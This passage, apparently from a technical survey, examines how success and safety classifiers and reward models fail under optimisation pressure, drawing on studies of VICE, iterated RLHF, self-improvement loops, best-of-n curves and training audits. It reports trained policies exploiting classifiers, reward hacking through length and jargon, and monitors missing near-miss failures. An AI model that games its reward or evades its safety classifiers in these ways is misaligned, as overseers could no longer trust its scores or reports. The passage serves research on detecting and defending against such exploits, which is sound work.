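VICE needs no human labels after the start, but its automatic labels become less accurate as the policy improves, because it labels the policy's states negative even when they are successes. Suppose each training batch contains 50 of the user's successes and 50 states from the policy, and the classifier cannot tell the user's successes from the policy's. If the policy succeeds 10% of the time, the batch contains 55 successes, 50 of them labeled positive, so the classifier's best estimate of the probability that a success is labeled positive is 91%. If the policy succeeds 90% of the time, the batch contains 95 successes, with the same 50 labeled positive, so the estimate drops to 53% and the same state earns a lower reward.

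True failures should still score lower, since the user's examples contain no failures. The greater danger is that the classifier starts to distinguish the user's successes from the policy's by irrelevant details, such as small habits in the user's examples.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in a closely related method, which trains a classifier to tell an agent's episodes from an expert's. Their "false negatives" are successful agent episodes labeled negative. The agents followed written instructions, such as "put the green ball next to the red key", in a simple grid world. As a diagnostic test, the researchers used the simulator's record of true success to remove the agent's successful episodes from the negative examples. The agent never received this information as a reward.

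They also tried a remedy that needs no such record. They paired each agent episode with a randomly chosen wrong instruction, which made it almost certainly a failure for that instruction, and added a second classifier that learned to recognise unfinished demonstrations. The table shows success rates with the smallest set of demonstrations:

| Task | All agent episodes count as failures | True successes removed | Wrong instructions and second classifier |
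|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

With 64 times as many demonstrations, removing the mislabelled successes improved results by only 1.0 to 2.5 percentage points. Mislabelled successes therefore do the most harm when genuine examples are scarce, as they usually are in safety work.

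One variant took its negative examples from expert demonstrations instead of the agent's episodes, either pairing them with the wrong instruction or cutting them off before the end. A developer could therefore train the classifier once and freeze it. These examples are hard negatives because they look competent and differ from a success in only one respect. With the smallest set of demonstrations, the agents reached success rates of 99.4%, 93.1% and 96.9% on the three tasks, far above those with the ordinary retrained classifier. Without the unfinished demonstrations, the success rate on the third task was only 53.1% even with the largest set, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary retrained classifier. Żołna and colleagues think the agent was exploiting the classifier. A frozen classifier can do better than a retrained one, but only if its negative examples cover the failures it would otherwise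 reward.

### Asking a person about the highest-scoring states

A person can correct the automatic labels, but not for all of the tens of thousands of states in a run. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) ask a person about very few of them. At fixed intervals, their method shows the person an image of the state that the classifier has rated most likely to be a success since the last question, and the person says whether it is a success.

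Many labelling schemes select the cases where the classifier is least certain. Singh and colleagues found that this worked less well than labelling high-scoring states, and the reason also applies to safety classifiers. Labelling a high-scoring state has a good chance of exposing a failure that the policy could exploit, while labels on uncertain states may improve accuracy on states the policy will never visit.

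They tested four versions on a real robot arm that learned from camera images, with 80 initial examples of success per task and 10 trials of each finished policy:

| Task | Questions | Both methods | Questions only | VICE only | Fixed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 25 | 100% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 75 | 100% | 0% | 60% | 0% |

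The questions covered no more than 0.4% of the steps in any run. In the combined method, a "no" adds nothing, because VICE already counts the state as a failure. A "yes" adds the state to the examples of success, which partly offsets VICE's tendency to count successes as failures once the policy begins to succeed. With only 10 trials per policy, the difference between success rates of 60% and 100% is uncertain, but the fixed classifier failed all 30 of its trials.

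A computer program can replace the person if developers have a complete model of the environment. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) trained a policy from 10,000 demonstrations of crossing a grid without entering an unsafe area. The policy learned where the goal was but had no examples of what to avoid, and it had an 82.6% probability of entering the unsafe area within 64 steps.

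They then added a model checker, a program that calculates this probability exactly. Whenever a new policy exceeds the limit, the checker returns unsafe trajectories that account for the excess, and the next round of learning moves the policy away from them. With a limit of 20%, the final probability was 19.0%, and with a limit of 5% it was 4.2%. Developers rarely have an exact model of the environment for real robots and chatbots, so these results mostly show what retraining can achieve with perfect labels rather than what developers can usually expect.

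### Repeated rounds with fresh labels

Developers of language models often retrain the reward model between rounds of policy training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied four such rounds. In each, the latest policy wrote two replies to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better reply. The researchers trained a new, much smaller reward model on these choices and then optimised a policy against it.

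In the first round, the gold score fell sharply and became negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score had narrowed. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it gave the reward model four times as much data by the end, so that result doesn't show that recent data matter. When the researchers trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, however, the fourth-round policy still did much better than the first-round policy, which had the same amount of data and the same starting point. This shows that labels on the policy's recent replies were worth more than labels on its original ones.

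Restarting each round from the original policy was the safest choice. Policies that continued training from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. By then their outputs had become less varied, so even a better reward model had fewer alternatives to reward.

Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distribution of the reward model's scores with that of the gold model's. In every round, the two distributions grew more similar as the policy's replies came to resemble those in the latest training set, then less similar as the policy moved past them. Retraining changed which replies the reward model scored reliably, but the next policy still moved outside that range.

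### Retraining on the reward model's own rankings

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) try to do without fresh labels, which are expensive. Their reward model receives the policy's hidden states, the numbers the policy computes internally as it processes a reply. After each policy update, they take the replies that the reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt, treat them as preferred and rejected, and train a small part of the reward model on these pairs. A second training objective spreads out the scores of replies to the same prompt.

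They compared this with a frozen reward model and with one that learned from its own rankings without the hidden states. The table gives the policies' win rates:

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-3B, dialogue | LLaMA3-8B, dialogue | Pythia-2.8B, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Retrained on its own rankings | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Retrained with the policy's hidden states | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

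When the reward model learned only from its own rankings, results improved slightly on dialogue and got worse on summaries. The improvement came mainly from the hidden states, which also raised the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the LLaMA policy.

The result is encouraging for general quality but doesn't settle the question for safety, because Huang, Xia and colleagues did not measure how often their policies broke a safety rule. If the classifier misses a violation and gives that reply the highest score in its group, the update uses it as the preferred reply and can raise its score further. The update can correct the mistake only if the hidden states contain information that the text did not.

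### Following a classifier through a self-improvement loop

*Keep or Roll Back?* shows what happens over many rounds when a success classifier supplies its own training labels. In each round, or *generation*, a robot policy attempts a task, the classifier labels the attempts, and the policy trains on those labelled as successes. The classifier then retrains on its own labels and helps decide whether the new policy should replace the old one. The researchers surveyed 56 such loops for robots and cars, and none both reported results for every generation and measured how far the policy exploited the classifier.

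The first experiments used a simulated arm that had to put a can of soup, a block of cream cheese or a bottle of sauce into a basket. The starting policies succeeded in 66%, 75% and 49% of attempts, respectively. Every generation made 300 attempts from new starting conditions, and the simulator recorded whether the object really ended up in the basket.

In the runs where the classifier decided which policies to keep, its average miss rate was 5% in the first generation and peaked at 32% in the sixth. The rise was uneven, and in the final generation the miss rate ranged from 0% in some runs to 100% in others.

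In the generation that the researchers examined most closely, the classifier labeled 65 of 196 failures as successes. In these failures, the gripper was still holding the can at the edge of the basket when the attempt ended, and the last camera image differed from that of a success by only a few pixels. Retraining had not caused this error. A copy of the classifier saved before the loop gave two of these failures success scores of 0.96 and 0.95, so the new policy had exposed a weakness that was already there.

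Retraining did cause other errors. In three generations of one run, the classifier had just been retrained on a batch with no failures, and it then passed failures that the frozen copy rejected. In one case it passed all 36 of the next policy's failures, while the frozen copy passed none. A successful policy had left the classifier with no negative examples, whereas in VICE a successful policy fills the negative examples with successes. Keeping old failures in the training set would be a natural safeguard, consistent with the benefit Wolf and colleagues found from pooling their data.

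Despite these errors, the policies improved. On the original starting positions with new random seeds, the final policies' success rates were 21 percentage points higher than the starting policies' when the classifier decided which policies to keep, and 18 points higher when a hidden judge with access to the true outcomes decided. Over all recorded attempts, the classifier missed only 11% of failures and rejected almost no successes, so most of the training examples it chose were good. On new starting positions, the gains shrank to 2 points with the classifier and 6 with the judge, and one policy that the classifier had kept finished 13 points below its starting policy.

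When the researchers replayed the decisions with the frozen copy's labels, 7 of the 114 decisions changed, and no run would have kept a different policy. They did not use the frozen copy to select training examples, so this compares the two classifiers only for evaluating finished policies.

Larger general-purpose judges were not clearly better. Qwen3-VL-32B, the strongest vision-language model tested, passed only 3% of the 196 failures that looked like successes, but it rejected 31% of real successes across all attempts. The acceptance test agreed with the simulator's record in 26 of 38 generations when it used Qwen3-VL-32B's labels, compared with 35 when it used labels from the loop's own classifier.

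### Judge error and transfer gap

A loop can report a false gain even if its classifier makes no mistakes. Huang, Wan and colleagues therefore split the difference between the reported gain and the gain on hidden test conditions into two parts:

reported gain − hidden gain = judge error + transfer gap

Judge error is the gain the classifier reports minus the true gain, both measured on the loop's own data. Transfer gap is the true gain on that data minus the true gain on the hidden conditions. For example, if the classifier reports a gain of 10 points, the true gain on the same data is 4 points, and the policy is 2 points worse on the hidden conditions, then the judge error and the transfer gap are both 6 points. Retraining the classifier can reduce the judge error but not the transfer gap, because the loop's own data look the same whether or not a gain will carry over to the hidden conditions.

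In the basket tasks, the loop's data and the hidden conditions came from the same distribution, so the false gains were judge error. A driving experiment produced false gains from both judge error and a difference in distribution. The policy planned routes from recorded drives in Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and the hidden test used 16,685 frames from Boston. The true score was rule-based and ranged from 0 to 1. A learned critic predicted this score for 20 proposed routes per frame, and the policy trained on the routes the critic rated highest.

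Before any training, the critic passed 16% of the worst proposals on the loop's own frames and 38% of those in Boston. The researchers then retrained it either on true scores for 2,000 frames per generation or on its own preferences. After one generation, the reported gain exceeded the gain in Boston by 0.045 with true scores and by 0.095 with the critic's own preferences, so correct labels roughly halved the discrepancy. In all three runs where the critic was retrained on its own preferences and also selected which policies to keep, it accepted a policy that was worse in Boston than the previous one.

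The clearest transfer gap appeared in separate runs that began with a fully trained, publicly released policy. Its successors gained about 0.05 on the loop's own frames but lost between 0.075 and 0.107 in Boston. A judge with perfect knowledge of the loop's frames would have accepted 8 of these 15 policies. About 70% of the drop also appeared on unused drives from the three training cities, so most of the loss did not depend on Boston being a new city.

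### A hidden judge and a sequential test

The proposed remedy is to decide whether to keep a new policy without relying on the classifier. Before training starts, the researchers fix a set of test conditions and a true measure of success, and hide both from the training process. Afterwards, they run the old and new policies on the same hidden conditions, one pair at a time, and record the difference in score. After at least 10 pairs, they calculate an interval for the true average gain. They keep the new policy if the whole interval is above zero and reject it if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise they run more pairs, and if the result is still undecided when the budget runs out, they keep the old policy.

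Checking an ordinary confidence interval again and again raises the chance of a false result. This test allows for repeated checks by means of an imaginary gambler who bets against every possible value of the gain. For a candidate value m, the gambler's capital after several pairs is, in simplified form,

(1 + λ₁(d₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(d₂ − m)) × …

where each stake λ depends only on earlier pairs. Half the starting money bets that the gain is above m, and half that it is below. If m is the true gain, the game is fair, and a standard theorem limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value to 5%. The interval contains every m against which the gambler has not yet reached that level. It therefore covers the true gain at every moment of the test with a probability of at least 95%.

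For any single generation, the chance of accepting a policy that is no better than the old one is then at most 5%, however the policy was trained. This guarantee requires the hidden conditions to be drawn independently of both policies, so the training process must not have access to them. The driving loop reused the same Boston frames in every generation, so each decision to accept or reject a policy gave later generations a little information about those frames. The guarantee also covers only the average score, which can rise while rare violations become more common.

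On 76 pairs of driving policies whose true difference was known, the test accepted 11 of 12 real gains and none of 59 losses. A simple interval calculated once, after 50 drives, found almost as many gains with less than half the data. But recalculating it after every 10 drives led to accepting 5.9% of cases with no gain, above the intended 2.5%.

In a last driving loop, which learned from expert drivers, the learned critic made the opposite error. Eleven new policies made real gains over the starting policy, and the hidden test accepted all of them, but the critic accepted only one. The score rose from 0.638 to 0.674 under the hidden test and to 0.649 under the critic. Using true scores on the loop's own frames raised it further, to 0.689, because in this loop the gains carried over to Boston.

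The researchers also tested a published driving policy on a full-size electric van, before and after reinforcement learning raised its simulated score from 0.861 to 0.904. The later version drove further into a left-hand curve in all six paired drives, by about 10 metres on average. Neither version finished the route, and six pairs were too few for the sequential test to reach a decision.

### Why a good score on the newest batch is not a forecast

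Suppose the developer in the running example retrains classifier A on the 1,000 outputs of the trained policy, including the 27 violations that A missed. The new classifier catches 29 of the 30 violations in that batch and flags 2% of the safe outputs, so it is 98% accurate. This is a real improvement, and these results measure how well the new classifier judges the current policy's outputs.

Retraining the classifier changes which outputs the next policy is rewarded for. A kind of violation that the present policy produces once in 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from the batch. If the new classifier misses it, then by the KL bound given earlier, a policy at a divergence of only 1 from the present one could produce it in up to 22% of its outputs. Fresh labels help only with exploits that appear in the batch and that the labeller recognises.

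In the basket experiments, two classifiers that agreed closely on the newest batch of attempts could still classify the next policy's attempts very differently. The retrained classifier and its frozen copy never disagreed about more than 12 of the 300 attempts collected in each generation, but they disagreed about as many as 68 of the next policy's 300 test attempts.

Huang, Wan and colleagues also tried to predict, one generation ahead, when there would be a large gap between reported and hidden gains. In the driving runs, the best of 13 warning signs was the frozen critic's agreement with the true score. It ranked a generation with such a gap above one without it 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the basket tasks, a change in how far the arm moved up and down was a better warning sign, at 81%. Forecasts of the next policy's true gain based on the two previous generations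 were no better than a fixed range chosen before the run. The true gain fell within the forecast range in 48 of 114 generations for the basket tasks and 17 of 45 for driving.

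## How can a classifier be tested under optimisation pressure?

The most direct test is to train a policy against the classifier and have an independent judge label the policy's outputs. A full training run is slow and expensive, so developers also use cheaper tests that apply less optimisation pressure or none. These can reveal a bad classifier early, but a trained policy may still exploit a classifier that passes them.

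### How many labels a static test needs

The easiest step is for developers to report the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately on the held-out test they already run, at the threshold that training will use. When Cundy and Gleave changed their lie detector's threshold, its miss rate fell from 32% to 0.2%, so a rate measured at another threshold can be badly misleading.

Both rates also need error bars, usually a Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains every true rate reasonably compatible with the observed count. *PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses this interval to build safety guarantees for a robot. For classifier A's 5 misses in 100 violations, the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. For its miss frequency, 5 in 1,000 outputs, the interval runs from 0.16% to 1.16%. If missed violations always score highest, the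 chance that best-of-100 returns a violation could then be anywhere from 15% to 69%.

A classifier that catches all n violations in a test could still plausibly have a miss rate as high as about 3/n. A classifier with miss rate m catches n violations in a row with probability (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is roughly 3/n.

| Miss rate to rule out | Violations needed, with no misses | Outputs to label if 10% are violations | Outputs to label if 3% are violations |
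|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | 59 | 590 | 2,000 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 30,000 | 100,000 |

So if the classifier misses none of 300 violations, its miss rate is below about 1%. By the same arithmetic, showing that miss frequency is below 0.01%, classifier B's level, takes about 30,000 outputs without a miss, whatever the violation rate. The judge can skip outputs the classifier flags, since they can't be misses, but in the running example this saves only 11% of the labels.

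Developers can collect violations faster by writing them on purpose. The miss rate then applies to those violations, which may be easier or harder to catch than the policy's own. The formula also assumes that examples are independent, and 300 variations on one forbidden request provide much less evidence than 300 different requests.

No sample size fixes the main weakness of a static test, which is that the outputs come from before training.

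### Best-of-n curves

Best-of-n sampling applies optimisation pressure without training a policy. The developer draws n outputs for each prompt, keeps the one that scores best on the classifier and task reward, and has an independent judge label it. Repeating this for larger n gives a curve that shows whether true violations become more common as selection gets stronger.

This can save many labels. Suppose a developer draws 100 outputs for each of 300 prompts, and the judge finds no violations among the 300 selected outputs. The violation rate at n = 100 is then below about 1%. If missed violations always outscore safe outputs, this implies a miss frequency below 0.01%. The static test needed 30,000 labels to reach that bound, while this one needs 30,000 outputs but only 300 labels. If missed violations score lower, many of them won't show up in the curve, but selection rarely returns those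 anyway.

The test also distinguishes between classifiers that perform similarly on held-out data. With only 50 selected outputs at n = 100, classifier A would show about 20 violations in the worst case, and classifier B usually none or one.

The method of plotting true reward against optimisation pressure in this way comes from Gao and colleagues. They used a single pool of outputs per prompt and averaged over its subsets, which gives every point on the curve without fresh sampling. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the true reward:

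best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. In both formulas, the gain rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n, it falls to zero at four times the KL at the peak, so if the peak is at n = 16, the selected outputs are no better than random ones by about n = 4,200. For reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

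Gao and colleagues also found that reward models with the same held-out loss were about equally robust to optimisation at n = 1,000, whether they reached that loss through larger size or more training data. They call this weak evidence. All the reward models came from one family and learned from one gold judge, so they probably made more similar kinds of errors than reward models from different developers would.

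The reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tests this using GPT-4's preferences in place of the true reward. The formula's error was half that of a simple quadratic fit.

Later work has also changed what developers can conclude from a curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* adds the amount of training data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. It trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and measured the highest point of each best-of-n curve, up to n = 8,192. The best achievable gain grew roughly as

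√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. More optimisation therefore stops helping once K passes about log M, and more data helps very slowly. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, doubling 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 3%. The formula fitted well even after the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels. For the smallest reward models, though, plain log M fitted about equally well, and none of the experiments trained a policy.

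Over-optimisation can start early. In *APLOT* (2025), several standard reward models stopped improving a 7-billion-parameter policy's selected replies, or made them worse, once the KL divergence passed 2, which corresponds to picking the highest-scoring of 19 replies.

### What the top of the ranking hides

Average accuracy covers all outputs, while best-of-n mostly tests the highest-scoring ones. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a formula. Sort the replies to a prompt by score, and let Q(u) be the average true quality at position u, where 0 is the lowest score and 1 the highest. The true quality of best-of-n is then

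V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

When best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of 64 replies, nearly half of the selected replies come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if Q, the quality of replies at a given score, falls somewhere as the score rises. A safety developer can use the same formula with the share of safe outputs in place of quality.

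They also work out which scoring errors cause a downturn. Independent, normally distributed noise never causes one, as in the simple model of the loss given earlier. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores eventually become unrelated to quality, and best-of-n falls back to the level of random choice. Errors that vary more for bad replies than for good ones can push best-of-n below random choice. In one simulated case of this kind, the scores ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

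A developer who tests up to n = 100 could easily miss a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of scores. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extending a rising curve beyond the number of outputs drawn.

Gao and colleagues fitted their best-of-n formula to data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, but they were predicting average reward, which changed smoothly in their experiment. A rare violation doesn't affect the curve until n is large enough for sampling to find it, so results at smaller n can't reveal it.

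A best-of-n curve is also only a rough guide to policy-gradient training. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the reward model's score instead of KL, the two methods looked more alike, so that score is a better basis for comparing them. However, they caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the fitted curves may not hold for policies that can.

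### Benchmarks checked against trained policies

Developers can avoid some training runs by using tests that other researchers have already compared with training results. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations. It scores reward models on 12 metrics, using two sets of data. The first contains 16,038 pairs of replies that users compared and voted on at Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. The second contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, such as maths and programming problems, and 32 replies to each.

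To find out which metrics matter, Frick and colleagues trained nine policies, each with a different public reward model. Each reward model scored 16 replies to each of 8,000 prompts, and selected one preferred and one rejected reply per prompt. The researchers then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each model's selections. Chatbot Arena users compared the policies without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes over six days.

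Plain accuracy on the human-labelled pairs predicted the votes best, with a correlation of 0.77. Metrics based on how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots had almost no correlation with the votes. Scores on RewardBench, the older benchmark, were negatively correlated with the results for these leading reward models. The way researchers measure accuracy affects how well it predicts results, as Wen and colleagues had found when they varied the response ranks and the number of responses per prompt.

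The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues gave more weight to the categories of prompt where each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a policy can exploit a weakness in any category. This supports reporting a safety classifier's miss rate on its worst topic or language as well as its average miss rate.

The evidence is limited because the 12,190 votes cover only nine policies. A correlation of 0.77 from nine points has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the best of many metrics will look more predictive than it is. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the untrained Llama, though within the margin of error. DPO also gives a policy little chance to explore a reward model's errors, as the lie-detector experiment showed, so the results may not apply to PPO or GRPO.

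The benchmark directly measures over-optimisation. For prompts with checkable answers, it records the highest point of each reward model's best-of-n curve and the final point at n = 32. If the curve has fallen by then, selection went too far. This happened with many reward models on programming problems. Gui and colleagues later analysed the same replies for 65 combinations of task and reward model and found that failures at the top of the ranking were rare, and all in programming. Their measure of quality at the top predicted where limiting n would help, but only about as well as ordinary ranking accuracy did.

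*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' scores on a new benchmark with their performance in best-of-n sampling and PPO training. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including safety. In most areas, the reward model has to pick the one good reply out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

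Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the replies selected by best-of-16 on seven other tests. The reward models differed widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and selecting from only 16 replies applies mild optimisation pressure.

Under PPO, the relation between benchmark score and policy quality mostly disappeared. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good policies. Some of the top scorers hardly improved the policy, because they had been built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for good training results but not sufficient.

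Neither benchmark measures how often a trained policy breaks a safety rule. The leading reward models in *RewardBench 2* already score 88–97% on its safety questions, which leaves little room to tell them apart. Developers can also tune reward models to popular benchmarks. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports that different reward models came first on different benchmarks, and warns that tuning for one may lower scores on others and possibly make the trained policy worse.

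### Adversarial tests

An adversarial test searches for inputs on which the classifier fails. People can write these inputs, a program can alter existing examples, or a second model can learn to produce them. The search resembles what a policy does during training, but an adversarial test can look only for violations.

A simple test draws n violations and keeps the one that the classifier rates safest. If misses are independent and classifier A misses 5% of violations, the chance that at least one gets past it is 40% with 10 attempts and 99.4% with 100. For classifier B, which misses 0.1%, the chance is only 9.5% with 100 attempts. An attack's success rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports the number of attempts.

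Small changes to a reward model's input can greatly affect how well it selects answers. Gui and colleagues had four reward models score the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, with and without the question. With the question included, one model gave its best results when choosing from 64 answers. Without it, the best results came from choosing among 4, and the share of correct answers fell by 6 percentage points as the number rose to 256. There was no significant fall when a placeholder replaced the question, so the model seems to have been sensitive to the format as well as to the missing information. They also cite PRM-BiasBench, a test that corrupts steps in written reasoning, which found that fluent but corrupted steps can keep a high reward.

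Frick and colleagues object to tests built from artificial errors because these may not resemble the errors a policy makes naturally. A reward model could therefore do well on the tests and badly in training, or the reverse. This is a fair objection to using adversarial accuracy to predict performance in training, but it matters less when the aim is to find a flaw, since one working exploit is enough to show that a policy could learn it.

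Developers can add the exploits they find to the classifier's training data, as Dai and colleagues did between rounds. This adversarial training fixes those exploits and similar ones. The results of Żołna and colleagues suggest that hard examples help only if they cover the right failures. A search that finds no exploits gives no upper bound on the miss rate, because a policy in training may search longer or differently.

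### Auditing a training run

Short of testing a finished policy, the most informative test is to audit the classifier while the policy trains. At regular intervals, the developer samples fresh outputs from the current policy, has a trusted judge label them and compares the labels with the classifier's scores. The warning sign is that the scores rise while true performance stays flat or falls. In *GRAM* (2025), this happened early in PPO training with several standard reward models.

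Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, recorded an unusually fast failure. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was not a learned classifier but a simple formula that counted citations, legal jargon and words, and it ignored whether the answer was right. They checked true accuracy on 84 held-out questions:

| Training step (of 476) | Reward | True accuracy |
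|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy fell from 50.0% before training to 7.2% after it. The drop came mainly from replies that lacked a properly formatted answer, rather than from the policy becoming worse at law. The share of replies with such an answer fell from 90% to 11% as replies grew to fill the 256 tokens allowed. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the policy had learned to avoid answering or ran out of space.

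An audit at step 45 could have stopped the run after less than a tenth of its length. But with only 84 questions, the results are noisy. The fall from 50% to 44% is a difference of five answers, which chance could easily explain, and the fall to 33% is just over two standard errors. The experiment also used a single random seed.

The choice of measure for true performance can also hide a failure. Sahoo and Shenk also logged a signed score of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. On the 320 questions, its average would have fallen from about 0.10 to 0.03. That drop looks harmless because a policy that guesses and a policy that never answers both score near zero. Another of their measures compares gains in reward with gains in true score. It sets the conversion rate between the two during the first tenth of training, assuming that both are still improving together, but in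 this run accuracy was already falling by then.

Safety audits have a similar problem with averages, since a few serious violations barely move an average score. This is one reason Wolf and colleagues compared full distributions of scores. A developer can also focus the judge on outputs the classifier passed. In the running example, 27 of the 987 outputs that pass after training are violations. A random sample of 100 passing outputs would contain at least one violation 94% of the time, compared with 43% before training.

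Each check needs new labels, and repeated checks raise the chance of a false result. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1% at all of 20 checkpoints. The classifier must then catch about 600 violations without a miss at each checkpoint, instead of the 300 needed for a single check. A sequential test with a hidden judge, like the one in *Keep or Roll Back?*, can also handle repeated checks.

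### What a calibrated guarantee covers

Some methods give a guarantee rather than only an estimate. Park and colleagues give guarantees that are *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. "Approximately" means that the method gives a range for an error rate, and "probably" means that the range contains the true rate with a chosen probability, such as 99%, over the random choice of calibration data. As with conformal calibration, the guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the method is then more cautious.

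Park and colleagues applied this to a simulated robot that moves through homes using camera images. A classifier predicts whether the robot is about to enter a state from which it can no longer stop safely. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the robot brakes. They wanted the threshold that interfered as little as possible while keeping the chance of a collision below 10%.

Their key step is a bound that they can measure without running every possible threshold:

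P(collision) ≤ (share of runs that become unsafe without the classifier) × (miss rate at the first unsafe moment)

Until the robot brakes, it follows the same path as it would without the classifier, so it can reach an unsafe state only if the classifier passes the image at that moment. The original policy was safe in only about 30% of runs, so meeting the safety target required a miss rate of at most about 14% at those moments. Park and colleagues calculated Clopper–Pearson intervals for both rates and used the pessimistic end of each to choose the threshold. With that threshold, the robot met its safety target but reached its goal less often. A standard threshold of 0.5 did not meet the target.

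The calibration data came from runs of one policy, and both factors in the bound depend on that policy. The guarantee therefore no longer holds once a developer retrains the policy, even if the classifier has not changed. Park and colleagues state that their method cannot handle adversarial examples or the changes in data that are common in reinforcement learning.

A guarantee of this kind is therefore most useful after training. The developer freezes the policy, collects new runs not used in training, and calibrates the classifier on those. The result does not show whether the same classifier would be safe to train against next time.

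### Judges that share the same errors

Every method above, except the simplest static test, relies on a judge to check the classifier. Human labels are slow, so developers often use a second classifier. If both have a miss rate m, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share of violations that both miss is

m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

If two classifiers each miss 5% of violations and their errors are independent, both miss the same violation only 0.25% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 2.6%, so adding the second classifier only about halves the share of violations missed.

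The difference is larger after training. Suppose the policy has learned to commit only violations that the first classifier misses, chosen at random. If the two classifiers' errors are independent, the second still catches 95% of these violations. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it catches only 47.5%. A developer who relied on the second classifier's 5% miss rate on held-out data would then estimate the violation rate at half its true value.

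Sahoo and Shenk measured an extreme case. They designed a diagnostic called the Confidence Theater Score to detect replies that merely look expert. It used the same features as the reward (citations, jargon and length) and in practice depended almost entirely on length. Before training, scores on the 84 held-out questions ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. Afterwards, nearly all were close to 0.99, so the diagnostic could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Because the overlap was deliberate, the case illustrates the problem clearly but doesn't show how strongly the errors of two real classifiers are correlated.

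A judge that checks a different property can still be too weak to catch failures. Sahoo and Shenk also checked whether the policy's legal citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names they extracted after training passed, although several resembled distorted versions of real cases. Only a search of a legal database could have shown which cases existed.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models can reduce over-optimisation, but models built from the same base or trained on the same labels are likely to share some errors. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between their gold judge and the smaller reward models may keep their results from applying to human judgement. If the gold judge shares some of the smaller models' errors, it will score some exploited outputs as real improvements, and the true reward will fall sooner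 than the measured reward.
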